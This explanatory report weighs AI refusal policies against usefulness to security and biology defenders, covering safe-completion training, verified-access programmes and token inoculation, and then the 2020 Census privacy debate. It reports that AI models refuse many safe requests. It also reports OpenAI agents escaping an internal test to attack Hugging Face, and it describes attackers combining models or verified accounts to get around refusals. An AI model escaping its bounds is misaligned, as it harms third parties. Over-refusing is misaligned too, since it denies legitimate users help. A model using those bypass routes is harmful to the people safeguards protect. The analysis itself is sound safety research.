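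| Chance after asking the open-weight model | Gain that the refusal denies the intruder | Loss to a responder with the open-weight model | Loss to a responder without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no help) | 60 points | 60 points | 60 points |
| 60% | 25 points | 25 points | 60 points |
| 85% (as good as the closed model) | 0 points | 0 points | 60 points |

As the open-weight model improves, the refusal protects less but still hinders responders without such a model just as much. In the first row, the refusal still holds the intruder back fully, so there is no asymmetry. In the last row, it hinders only those responders.

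In July 2026, closed models had a large lead at writing exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, tested models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models gained full control of the program for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

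The lead was smaller in a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would have been harder.

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the results are a fair measure of what the safeguards withhold, but they don't show what the public could get from each model. With safeguards on, five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* produced no working exploits, while the open-weight models succeeded at about 60% of risky requests. A defender whose closed model refuses therefore gains a lot by switching to an open-weight one, even if the closed model is more capable.

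The lead may also have shrunk since July. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own test, and K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, scored 81%. Moonshot says the newer model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but outsiders cannot check this from an in-house test.

Supporters of restriction can reply that even a lead of a few months is valuable, because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This justifies keeping the strongest models away from attackers, but not refusing defenders, who cannot use the lead if safeguards block them too. That is one reason companies have set up verification programmes for security professionals.

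Evidence about which models attackers choose is mixed. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) expects them to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. Bianco says that state-sponsored groups moved to models they ran on their own computers after AI companies banned them. Yet the attackers who used Claude Code against thirty targets chose a monitored, closed model, presumably because it was better or more convenient than the alternatives. Restrictions can still hinder attackers like these.

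The Hugging Face intrusion is a weaker example of the asymmetry than it first seemed. When the company published its account, it did not know what had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from an internal security test. Bianco notes that OpenAI had removed their safeguards for the test. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but not that an attacker avoided them by choosing an open-weight model.

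Saxe, who opposes restrictions, observes that AI has so far mostly improved tactics that attackers already used, such as reconnaissance and deceiving employees, and that the predicted crisis has not arrived. If so, unrestricted models have not yet given attackers a decisive advantage over defenders who face refusals, which weakens part of the argument against restrictions. But it also weakens the case for strict refusals, since their benefit depends on attackers gaining a lot from AI.

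Some defenders can avoid restricted models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues already search for flaws and write exploits with models on their own systems, mainly for confidentiality. TechTarget reports that 15 security companies formed an alliance in July and proposed a design that lets their products switch models when one refuses. Smaller organisations could benefit from this without running a model themselves. But losing access to one model can still leave flaws undiscovered, even if the substitute is equally good on average. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the flaws, and the major models overlapped surprisingly little in what they found.

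People who make the asymmetry argument tend to overlook that attackers can also combine models, as in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues. In cybersecurity, an attacker could use an unrestricted open-weight model for the steps that a closed model refuses and the closed model for everything else. The closed model's harmless-looking answers would then be more useful to the attacker, because the open-weight model could assemble them. Limits on those answers could still matter wherever the closed model can provide information that the open-weight model can't.

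The case for lifting a restriction is therefore strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well. After the Hugging Face intrusion, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily, as Forlini reports. This seems right for the analysis that Hugging Face needed, because GLM-5.2 did it and was already available to attackers. His argument does not extend to the browser flaws in the government tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 24% and a closed model without safeguards would have given an attacker much more help.

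## Can partial answers or verified access reduce the cost?

On tasks like exploiting browser flaws, where closed models have a large lead, lifting the restrictions would help attackers as well as defenders. A company that wants to serve defenders therefore needs another approach, such as giving everyone less detailed answers, finding out who is asking, or training the model to judge requests more accurately.

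Less detailed answers could reduce the cost if attackers and benign users want different content, contrary to one of the four premises. Information about users gives the policy more to go on than the request alone, contrary to another. Better judgement is consistent with all four premises, so it can recover only the answers that the company never needed to withhold.

### Partial answers

In August 2025 OpenAI published a training method for partial answers, which it had used for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the intent that the prompt suggested. One test prompt asked for the specifications of a circuit that ignites fireworks from a distance. The older model o3 supplied them when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request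 was worded more bluntly.

Safe-completion training has two stages. First, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail to a restricted one, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives when even part of the answer would be unsafe. Then the model practises on more prompts, and other models score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for compliance with OpenAI's safety policy (s). The reward is the product of the two:

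reward = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. The invented scores below show how the reward works for a dual-use request.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

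The general explanation earns a much higher reward than either extreme. But the reply with the borderline detail earns slightly more, because multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets extra helpfulness outweigh a minor violation. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for strict adherence to the policy, yet this reward does not set a hard limit on violations.

Researchers tested safe-completion training by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe-completion training gave unsafe answers to dual-use prompts less often than the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, it was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness.

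GPT-5 also did better than o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often. When it gave an unsafe answer about biology, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3.

Yuan and colleagues averaged the helpfulness scores over safe answers only, so the scores can rise even while some benign users with dual-use requests get less than they did before. A fireworks technician who got the full specifications from o3 received an unsafe answer by this standard, so the average excludes its value to the technician. The average includes GPT-5's reply, which referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

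Human reviewers compared the models' replies, including unsafe ones, to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. This is better evidence that the method improves the tradeoff. However, these figures combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, and in the automatic grading helpfulness increased by far the most on malicious ones, so it remains unclear how much the technician gains.

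Partial answers have not replaced blocking. In the biology and cybersecurity tests, the later models GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still refused many safe requests. OpenAI tells even approved security customers that its safeguards may block, slow or reroute a request before the model completes it.

### Do partial answers add up?

A general answer may be safe by itself and still add to what an attacker knows. OpenAI's reward scores one reply to one prompt, so it doesn't limit what someone can learn from many replies.

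In the earlier example of an attack with 20 unrelated details, the cap let the system fully answer one request in 20. Now suppose the system gives partial answers instead, each worth 60% as much to a benign user as a full answer.

| Leakage from a partial answer, relative to a full one | Requests that can get a partial answer | Average value to benign users, relative to full answers |
|---|---|---|
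| 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 5% |

Partial answers are twelve times as useful as an occasional full answer in the first row of the table, but no better in the last. They help only if they remove a larger share of the leakage than of the value. Yuan and colleagues measured policy compliance rather than leakage, so we can't use their results to place safe-completions in this table.

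Safe-completion training rewards a full answer to a question that looks harmless, so inferential adversaries might get full answers rather than partial ones. The method protects better against someone who asks directly for the dangerous detail.

Giving a partial answer to a general question instead of refusing it avoids an unnecessary loss of usefulness. Partial answers can also reduce the loss that seemed unavoidable, if the benign user doesn't need the detail the attacker needs. That may be true of a responder removing malware, but not of one studying a captured exploit.

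### Who can get verified access?

A company that knows who is asking can give a defender and an attacker different answers to the same question. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for this purpose in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could provide further evidence that they were defenders. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

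| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
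| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its security work and attest to basic controls on its accounts. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must also document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance, and show its competence through certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

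No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI permits work only on systems the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Customers of either company need a separate arrangement to extend this access to their own clients.

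OpenAI's lower tier also leaves the standard safeguards in place on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Daybreak Red reduces refusals on those models, and individuals cannot apply for it. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets fewer refusals mainly on older models.

Most schemes for life scientists serve organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted institutions use its general models for approved purposes such as developing vaccines and diagnostics. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to OpenAI's specialised biology models. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier biology and requires a further review. OpenAI also has a plan for academic laboratories, but only at American universities.

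Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for security work does not extend to biology, because the cybersecurity programme leaves the biology safeguards unchanged.

### How should a biology provider check its users?

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose vetting the users of specialised biology models, such as those that design proteins, according to four levels of risk. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level. The second level would require contact details and an affiliation with a relevant institution. At the third, the provider would verify the person's identity and check that they belong to the scientific community, for instance through their publications. At the highest level, the provider would also check documents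 for a specific project.

Carter and Butchello would relax these requirements by one level if the provider kept the model on its own servers and supervised its use. Anyone with a downloaded copy could remove its safeguards, so their proposal would let more people use a risky model on the provider's servers than download it.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, borrow from the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their staff, and the provider would screen the model's outputs and monitor each user's behaviour over time. Reviewers could then consider information that isn't in the request, such as the user's declared project. If two researchers generated sequences that resemble parts of a virus, a reviewer would let the one with a declared project on influenza vaccines continue. The same output would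 lead to a closer investigation of a researcher whose declared project was on mitochondria, the cell structures that produce energy.

### How does identity change the frontier?

Suppose 1,000 benign users and 100 attackers each send the same request, and the cap allows full answers to 5% of attackers. Without verification, the policy has to treat everyone alike, so it can give full answers to only 50 benign users.

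Now suppose verification admits 80% of benign users and 1% of attackers. The policy answers everyone who is verified, including one of every 100 attackers. The cap allows it to answer four of the other 99, so it can also answer about 4% of unverified requests, chosen at random.

| Group | Number | Full answers without verification | Full answers with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign users who pass | 800 | 40 | 800 |
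| Benign users who do not pass | 200 | 10 | 8 |
| Attackers | 100 | 5 | 5 |

With verification, the number of benign users who get a full answer rises from 50 to 808, and attackers get no more answers than before. Reading the requests more accurately could not have achieved this, because the total variation distance between the two groups is 0 when the policy uses only wording. The distance rises to 0.79 when the policy can also use verification.

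The 200 benign users who do not pass are slightly worse off, because the admitted attacker uses up part of the cap. The gain for the benign users who pass depends heavily on keeping attackers out. If verification admitted 10% of attackers instead of 1%, the policy could answer only half of the verified requests, so 400 benign users would get a full answer.

This calculation limits what attackers learn as a group, but the guarantee that Glukhov and colleagues define must hold for each attacker. An attacker who passes verification gets a full answer every time, so verification can make it rare for attackers to obtain dangerous answers but cannot by itself limit what a successful impostor learns. To meet the stricter guarantee, the company would have to apply the same cap to verified users, which would remove the benefit of verification.

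Continued monitoring can partly fill this gap. A verified account links a person's requests, and in Sun and colleagues' model, stopping attacks reduced usefulness much less when benign users were recognisable. But an impostor with several verified accounts could still split the questions among them.

### Who bears the cost of verification?

Applying for verified access takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Even two days is a long time during a break-in, so responders have to apply before they need help. After approval, an administrator must also turn on access for the right people on most of Anthropic's products.

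They also give up privacy. Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's checks include a government ID and know-your-customer screening. Anthropic also keeps customers' data to monitor for misuse. With Mythos models it does so for 30 days by default, though some organisations are exempt. If a customer is investigating a break-in, that data could include stolen passwords and customer records.

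Some benign users cannot qualify at all. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification. OpenAI once withdrew access from individuals because of an error in its own verification process and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's programme accepted at once but OpenAI's rejected, even though the identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they could not escalate the case. One complaint cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same person.

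Biology programmes can exclude people because they lack institutional standing. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria and report one expert's view that a human should assess the evidence.

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for that person's conduct. They treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That inference seems weak, because an institution might refuse simply to avoid blame for an outsider's misconduct.

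Companies can reduce the danger of stolen credentials, but the precautions burden honest users too. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register a physical security key, which holds a login credential that can't be copied. Users who lose every way of signing in must use a recovery key and wait 48 hours, and those without one may lose the account permanently. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the keys that their software uses to reach its models at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows such long-lived keys.

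None of this stops an insider with genuine credentials. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, so a dishonest employee could have access without individual review. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves the insider problem and that well-resourced states could set up front institutions.

OpenAI's biology terms make the customer institution responsible for much of this risk. The institution must have ways to report misconduct, controls against insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so.

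Verification provides information beyond the request itself, so it can reduce a loss of usefulness that no better classifier could. It also shifts part of the burden. Vetted users give up time and privacy to get answers, their employers take on supervision and liability, and benign users who cannot pass verification are still refused.

### Can a model learn to refuse more precisely?

Many false refusals require neither a vaguer answer nor an identity check, because the request already contains enough information to show that it is harmless. Unlearning and refusal training often suppress such answers along with the hazardous ones. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more selectively if it has learned the dangerous answers too. Their method, token inoculation, marks hazardous text instead of deleting it:

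1. Software scores each sentence in a collection of biology documents by whether its wording is closer to the manipulation of organisms or to clinical work. It puts a special marker before the sentences with high hazard scores, which were about 40% of the total in the main test.
2. The researchers train an existing model further on this text, so that it associates the marker with hazardous material.
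3. They then fine-tune it on hazardous questions. When the marker is present, the example reply gives the answer. When it is absent, the example reply is a refusal.
4. The provider runs the finished model without the marker, so the model refuses hazardous questions by default.

Users could not unlock the answers by typing the marker themselves. When the researchers added it to hazardous questions, the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%.

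Lee and colleagues compared the method with ordinary refusal training and several unlearning methods, including RMU. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model that had to write its own answers. The virology questions come from a standard test of general knowledge and are close in subject to the hazardous questions.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Replies to hazardous questions with actionable detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
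|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU unlearning | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

Token inoculation produced half as many actionable replies as RMU and more correct answers about virology. RMU seldom refused, but its wrong answers to hazardous questions could still contain usable details. Token inoculation also preserved more virology knowledge than refusal training, but it produced about twice as many actionable replies, so the two methods may simply strike different balances between safety and usefulness. Each result comes from a single training run.

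The multiple-choice tests provide stronger evidence, because Lee and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds and tried a range of settings. Refusal training reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 79.2% to 1.9%, but it also cut the average score on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%. Token inoculation reduced hazardous accuracy less, to 17.9%, but kept the average score at 74.2%. Across the range of hazardous accuracy its settings covered, it preserved more general knowledge than any alternative.

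The model with token inoculation still refused 30% of the virology questions when it had to write its own answers, but its share of correct answers fell by less than five percentage points. This suggests that the original model would have got most of the refused questions wrong. For users with harder questions or a more capable model, the same refusal rate could reduce usefulness much more.

To test whether knowing the hazardous answers helps, Lee and colleagues varied the proportion of answers given with the marker that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. If this holds for larger models, deleting hazardous material may make it harder for a model to recognise which related questions are safe.

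However, the knowledge remains in the model. Anyone who could download the model could insert the marker and ask for the answers, so the method suits closed models but not open-weight ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lee and colleagues suggest that an open-weight release would need additional defences.

Token inoculation reduces unnecessary refusals by helping a model distinguish between questions that differ in content. It cannot help when a responder and an intruder ask the same question, and the tests did not include attackers who combine answers to the related questions that the model starts answering again. A provider could, though, insert the marker only for verified researchers, who would then get answers that the same model refuses to give the public.

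## What does the dispute over the 2020 United States Census show?

Better classifiers, partial answers and verified access can make AI systems more useful to benign users without increasing leakage, but none of them determines how much leakage to accept. AI companies mostly decide that in private. The US Census Bureau had to settle a similar question in public for its 2020 census, and people have argued about its decision ever since.

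The Census Bureau must publish useful counts and keep individual answers confidential. States use the counts to draw voting districts, and researchers use them for work such as calculating local death rates. But it is a crime to publish anything that identifies what a particular person reported (Dwork and colleagues, 2026, *An American privacy emergency*). The two duties conflict most in census blocks, the smallest areas with published figures, because some blocks have only one resident.

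For the 2010 census, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of households elsewhere and then published more than 150 billion statistics. It assumed that tables were much safer than individual records, so it published tables for every block but released individual records only as a 10% sample, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people.

### Rebuilding records from tables

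The Bureau later tested that assumption by attacking its own tables in the way Dinur and Nissim's theorem suggests. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, led the work. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account.

One example is a block in Alabama with 16 residents. A table of residents by sex and age lists one man aged 67 to 69. Another table, restricted to white residents who are not Hispanic, also lists one man of that age. Combining the tables gives a record of his sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Anyone who knows his name and age can attach his name to the record. In larger blocks, software searches for a set of records that fits every table.

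The Bureau's first attack used nine tables to rebuild individual records. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) reports that 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched someone in the same block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. *Equitable differential privacy* puts the match rate at 70.98% if the age could be wrong by a year. To add names, the Bureau linked the rebuilt records to commercial databases by block, sex and age. It confirmed the identities of 16.85% of the population, or about 52 million people. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, reports that about 180 million people would be identified in a worst case, where the attacker had the names and addresses from the census itself.

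Abowd and colleagues used 34 tables and refined the matching.

| Result | First attack | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Records that match, including exact age | 46.48% | 46.6% |
| Records that match, with some latitude on age | 70.98% (within one year) | 91.9% (same age group) |
| People re-identified with commercial data | 52 million | 68 million |
| People re-identified with accurate data | About 180 million | 208.5 million |

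The match rate for exact age hardly changed. The 91.9% figure is so much higher because a match requires only the right age group, and most groups for adults over 21 cover three to five years. Matching by age group is a reasonable test of the danger, since an attacker who already knows someone's birth date needs only enough detail to pick out the right record. Sex and age were enough to single out 44% of people within their blocks.

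Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so the Bureau's version proved nothing. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much the possible reconstructions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted the tables when ages were grouped. Across the country, no alternative could differ in more than 20.1% of records. An attacker can do this calculation from public data and learn which reconstructions are certain.

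The certainty applies only to the file the Bureau used to make the tables. That file included the swaps, so a few of its records were in the wrong place. Abowd and colleagues also found that each extra table helps the attacker. With 32 tables, only one reconstruction was possible for blocks that were home to 83 million people, and two more tables about race added another 14 million people.

### How many matches were luck?

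Ruggles and Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, argued that the Bureau should have compared its matches with the number that random guessing would produce. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then drew random combinations of age and sex. Someone in the block had the drawn combination 52.6% of the time. They also calculated that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an expected match rate of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

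Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation lets several guesses match the same person. If a block has one 40-year-old woman, five guesses of "woman, 40" count as five successes. Their own method removes each person after one match. They also tested what happens when households are swapped before the tables are made. With 5% of households swapped, 91.1% of the rebuilt records matched real ones by age group, but with 50% swapped, only 62.6% did. That drop is hard to explain if most matches were lucky.

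Their national results on re-identification, however, support the critics. They created two guessers that were given the sex and age group of everyone in each block and guessed only race and ethnicity. The table shows how often each method was right when the attacker used commercial data. The last column covers people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, who were the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction.

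| Method | Right for everyone | Right for people unlike their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Across the whole population, an attacker would have done better to ignore the reconstruction and guess that each person belonged to the majority. For people unlike their neighbours, that guess failed and the reconstruction was nearly always right. There were far fewer of these people than the headline figures counted. The attacker with commercial data made 587,000 inferences about them and got 560,000 right. With accurate names and ages, the attacker got 2.3 million out of 2.4 million right.

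The two sides were partly measuring different things. Abowd and colleagues cite Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a resident is white will usually be right, but the guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if the person's own answer made it possible. By that standard, most of the 68 million re-identifications are not clearly breaches, but most of the 560,000 are. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, similarly calls guessing the majority a "non-attack" because census data are supposed to make such inferences possible.

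Critics also doubt that anyone would bother to attack the published census data. Ruggles and Van Riper note that age, sex and race are often available from voter registration and other public records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, finds no documented case of an outsider using the published tables or records to learn a particular person's answers. This is evidence that attacks are rare, although a successful attacker would have little reason to announce it. Abowd and colleagues respond that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration. They also say, without having tested it, that other tables might reveal that someone has adopted a child or has more people in their home than the lease allows.

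### How the Bureau set the noise

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy. It added random errors to population counts below the state level and left the state totals exact, since these decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The parameter ε (epsilon, which stood for a leakage cap earlier) sets the amount of noise. In the strict form of differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε:

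P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

If ε were 0, the tables would be useless because nobody's answers could affect them. A higher ε means less noise and weaker protection. In the simplest method, the typical error in a count is about 1.4/ε people, which is 14 people when ε is 0.1 and one or two when ε is 1. The error does not depend on the size of the place, so an error of 14 would make little difference to a city's count but could double a hamlet's. The total ε is a budget that the Bureau divides among all its statistics. As the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes, the budget grows with the number of queries.

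The Bureau released its first trial data in October 2019, applying the new system to the 2010 census so that users could compare the results with the published counts. It released more versions in 2020 and April 2021, and users commented each time. *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021) gives the earlier privacy-loss budget and the April one. *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021) gives the final budget for the redistricting data.

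| Version | ε for people | ε for housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 trial data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

People who use the data, including redistricting experts and demographers, pressed for a higher ε. A Bureau committee made the final decision after a last round of comments. It used most of the June increase for total population and for race and ethnicity in block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) and larger areas. WCNC, a local television station, reported that the final ε was significantly higher than in the versions critics had objected to. Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's acting director, said the decision struck the best balance between detailed statistics and the duty to protect privacy.

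An ε of 19.61 is hard to interpret as a privacy guarantee. Under the strict formula, a total ε of 4.5 would allow a factor of 90, while 19.61 would allow a factor of more than 300 million. These factors are only a rough guide because the Bureau used a variant that compares whole distributions of results, and they describe the worst case for all the redistricting tables combined. A limit this loose does not establish how well the system protects a typical person, and repeating the attack gives better evidence.

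Abowd and colleagues did this by applying several methods to the 2010 data, including the 2020 system with the settings it later used for more detailed tables. They then attacked the results with commercial data. The table shows how often the attacker was right about people unlike their neighbours.

| Method of protection | Attacker right |
|---|---|
| Swap 5% of households | 98.2% |
| The Bureau's original 2010 method | 95.4% |
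| Swap 50% of households | 76.4% |
| Noise, as in 2020 | 21.7% |

With the noise, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half the households protected people much less than the noise did and made most statistics far less accurate, so it was well below the frontier. These comparisons are strong evidence that the Bureau chose a better method than swapping, but weaker evidence that it chose the right amount of noise, because a slightly higher or lower ε might also have stopped this attack.

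### Who lost accuracy?

Some of the strongest objections concerned redistricting, because districts must have nearly equal populations and the courts examine their racial composition. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, simulated drawing districts with the original 2010 data and the trial version. They assumed that mapmakers would treat the noisy counts as exact, and concluded that the noise would have "profound effects" on federal, state and local redistricting.

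The tests used trial data released before the Bureau raised ε to 19.61, so the final counts should have been more accurate. The Bureau had also set an accuracy target. In *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data*, it reported that the share of the largest demographic group differed from the published 2010 figure by no more than five percentage points at least 95% of the time. Five points could still matter in a district where a minority group is close to a majority. But the Bureau added that some of the difference came from errors that swapping had introduced into the 2010 figures, so critics who treated those figures as the truth were blaming the new system for some of the old one's errors.

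Demographers worried most about small places and small groups. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery warned in 2020 that the noise would distort death rates for minorities in rural areas, where adding or removing a few people can change a rate considerably. In a well-known example from the final tables, the 2020 census lists two residents in Monowi, a Nebraska village that had only one.

Abowd and colleagues show how the noise affects blocks of different sizes. The table gives the share of rebuilt records in each age group that matched the confidential ones.

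| People in the block | 2010 method | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 74.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 to 49 | 93.0% | 18.2% |
| 100 to 249 | 92.2% | 38.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 76.0% |

A low figure in the last column means both better protection and less accurate data. People in the smallest blocks were easiest to single out, so they gained the most privacy, but the published data on their blocks became the least reliable. The loss matters less for users who combine many blocks into a district or county, because many of the errors cancel out, but a health researcher studying one village cannot reduce the errors this way.

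Alabama sued in March 2021 (*Alabama v. Department of Commerce*), arguing that states were entitled to true counts for redistricting. In June a three-judge federal court refused to stop the Bureau, largely because nobody could yet show harm from data the Bureau had not published. The court did not decide whether the noise was lawful, and Alabama dropped the case that September. But the case made the Bureau's evidence easier to examine. Ruggles and Van Riper say that the attack had previously been documented only in tweets and presentation slides, and that they based their analysis on the more detailed description Abowd gave the court.

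### Choosing ε as a social choice

Before the Bureau settled on a number, Abowd had helped develop a theory of how to choose one. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat privacy and accuracy as two goods that a statistical agency produces from the same data. They use differential privacy to work out the most accuracy the agency can provide at each level of privacy. The best combination depends on how much people value each good. Their rule is to increase privacy until the benefit of a little more equals the harm from the accuracy lost.

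The rule works the same way in the other direction, starting with full privacy and raising ε. The values below are invented.

| Change in ε | Value of the accuracy gained | Cost of the privacy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 4 to 8 | $40 million | $20 million |
| 8 to 12 | $20 million | $30 million |

The first two steps are worthwhile and the third is not, so the agency should stop at 8. It has to add up the values for the whole population because everyone gets the same tables and the same ε, and someone who cares a lot about privacy cannot choose a lower one.

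The argument about lucky guesses affects the last column. If the agency decided that half of the apparent privacy loss would have happened anyway, the cost of the third step would fall to $15 million and the best ε would be at least 12. The possible range is much wider in the Bureau's case, from the 560,000 people in the most clearly exposed group to the 68 million re-identified nationally, more than 120 times as many. Using the smaller figure would leave out many people who were also at some risk, but using the larger one would count millions of lucky guesses as harm.

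Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that applying their rule requires better estimates of what people would pay for privacy and accuracy. The Bureau's increase from 4.5 to 19.61 seems to have depended more on accuracy targets and users' comments than on such estimates. That process favors people who know they are losing something, because a demographer can compare two tables and object, while someone whose answers are exposed will probably never find out.

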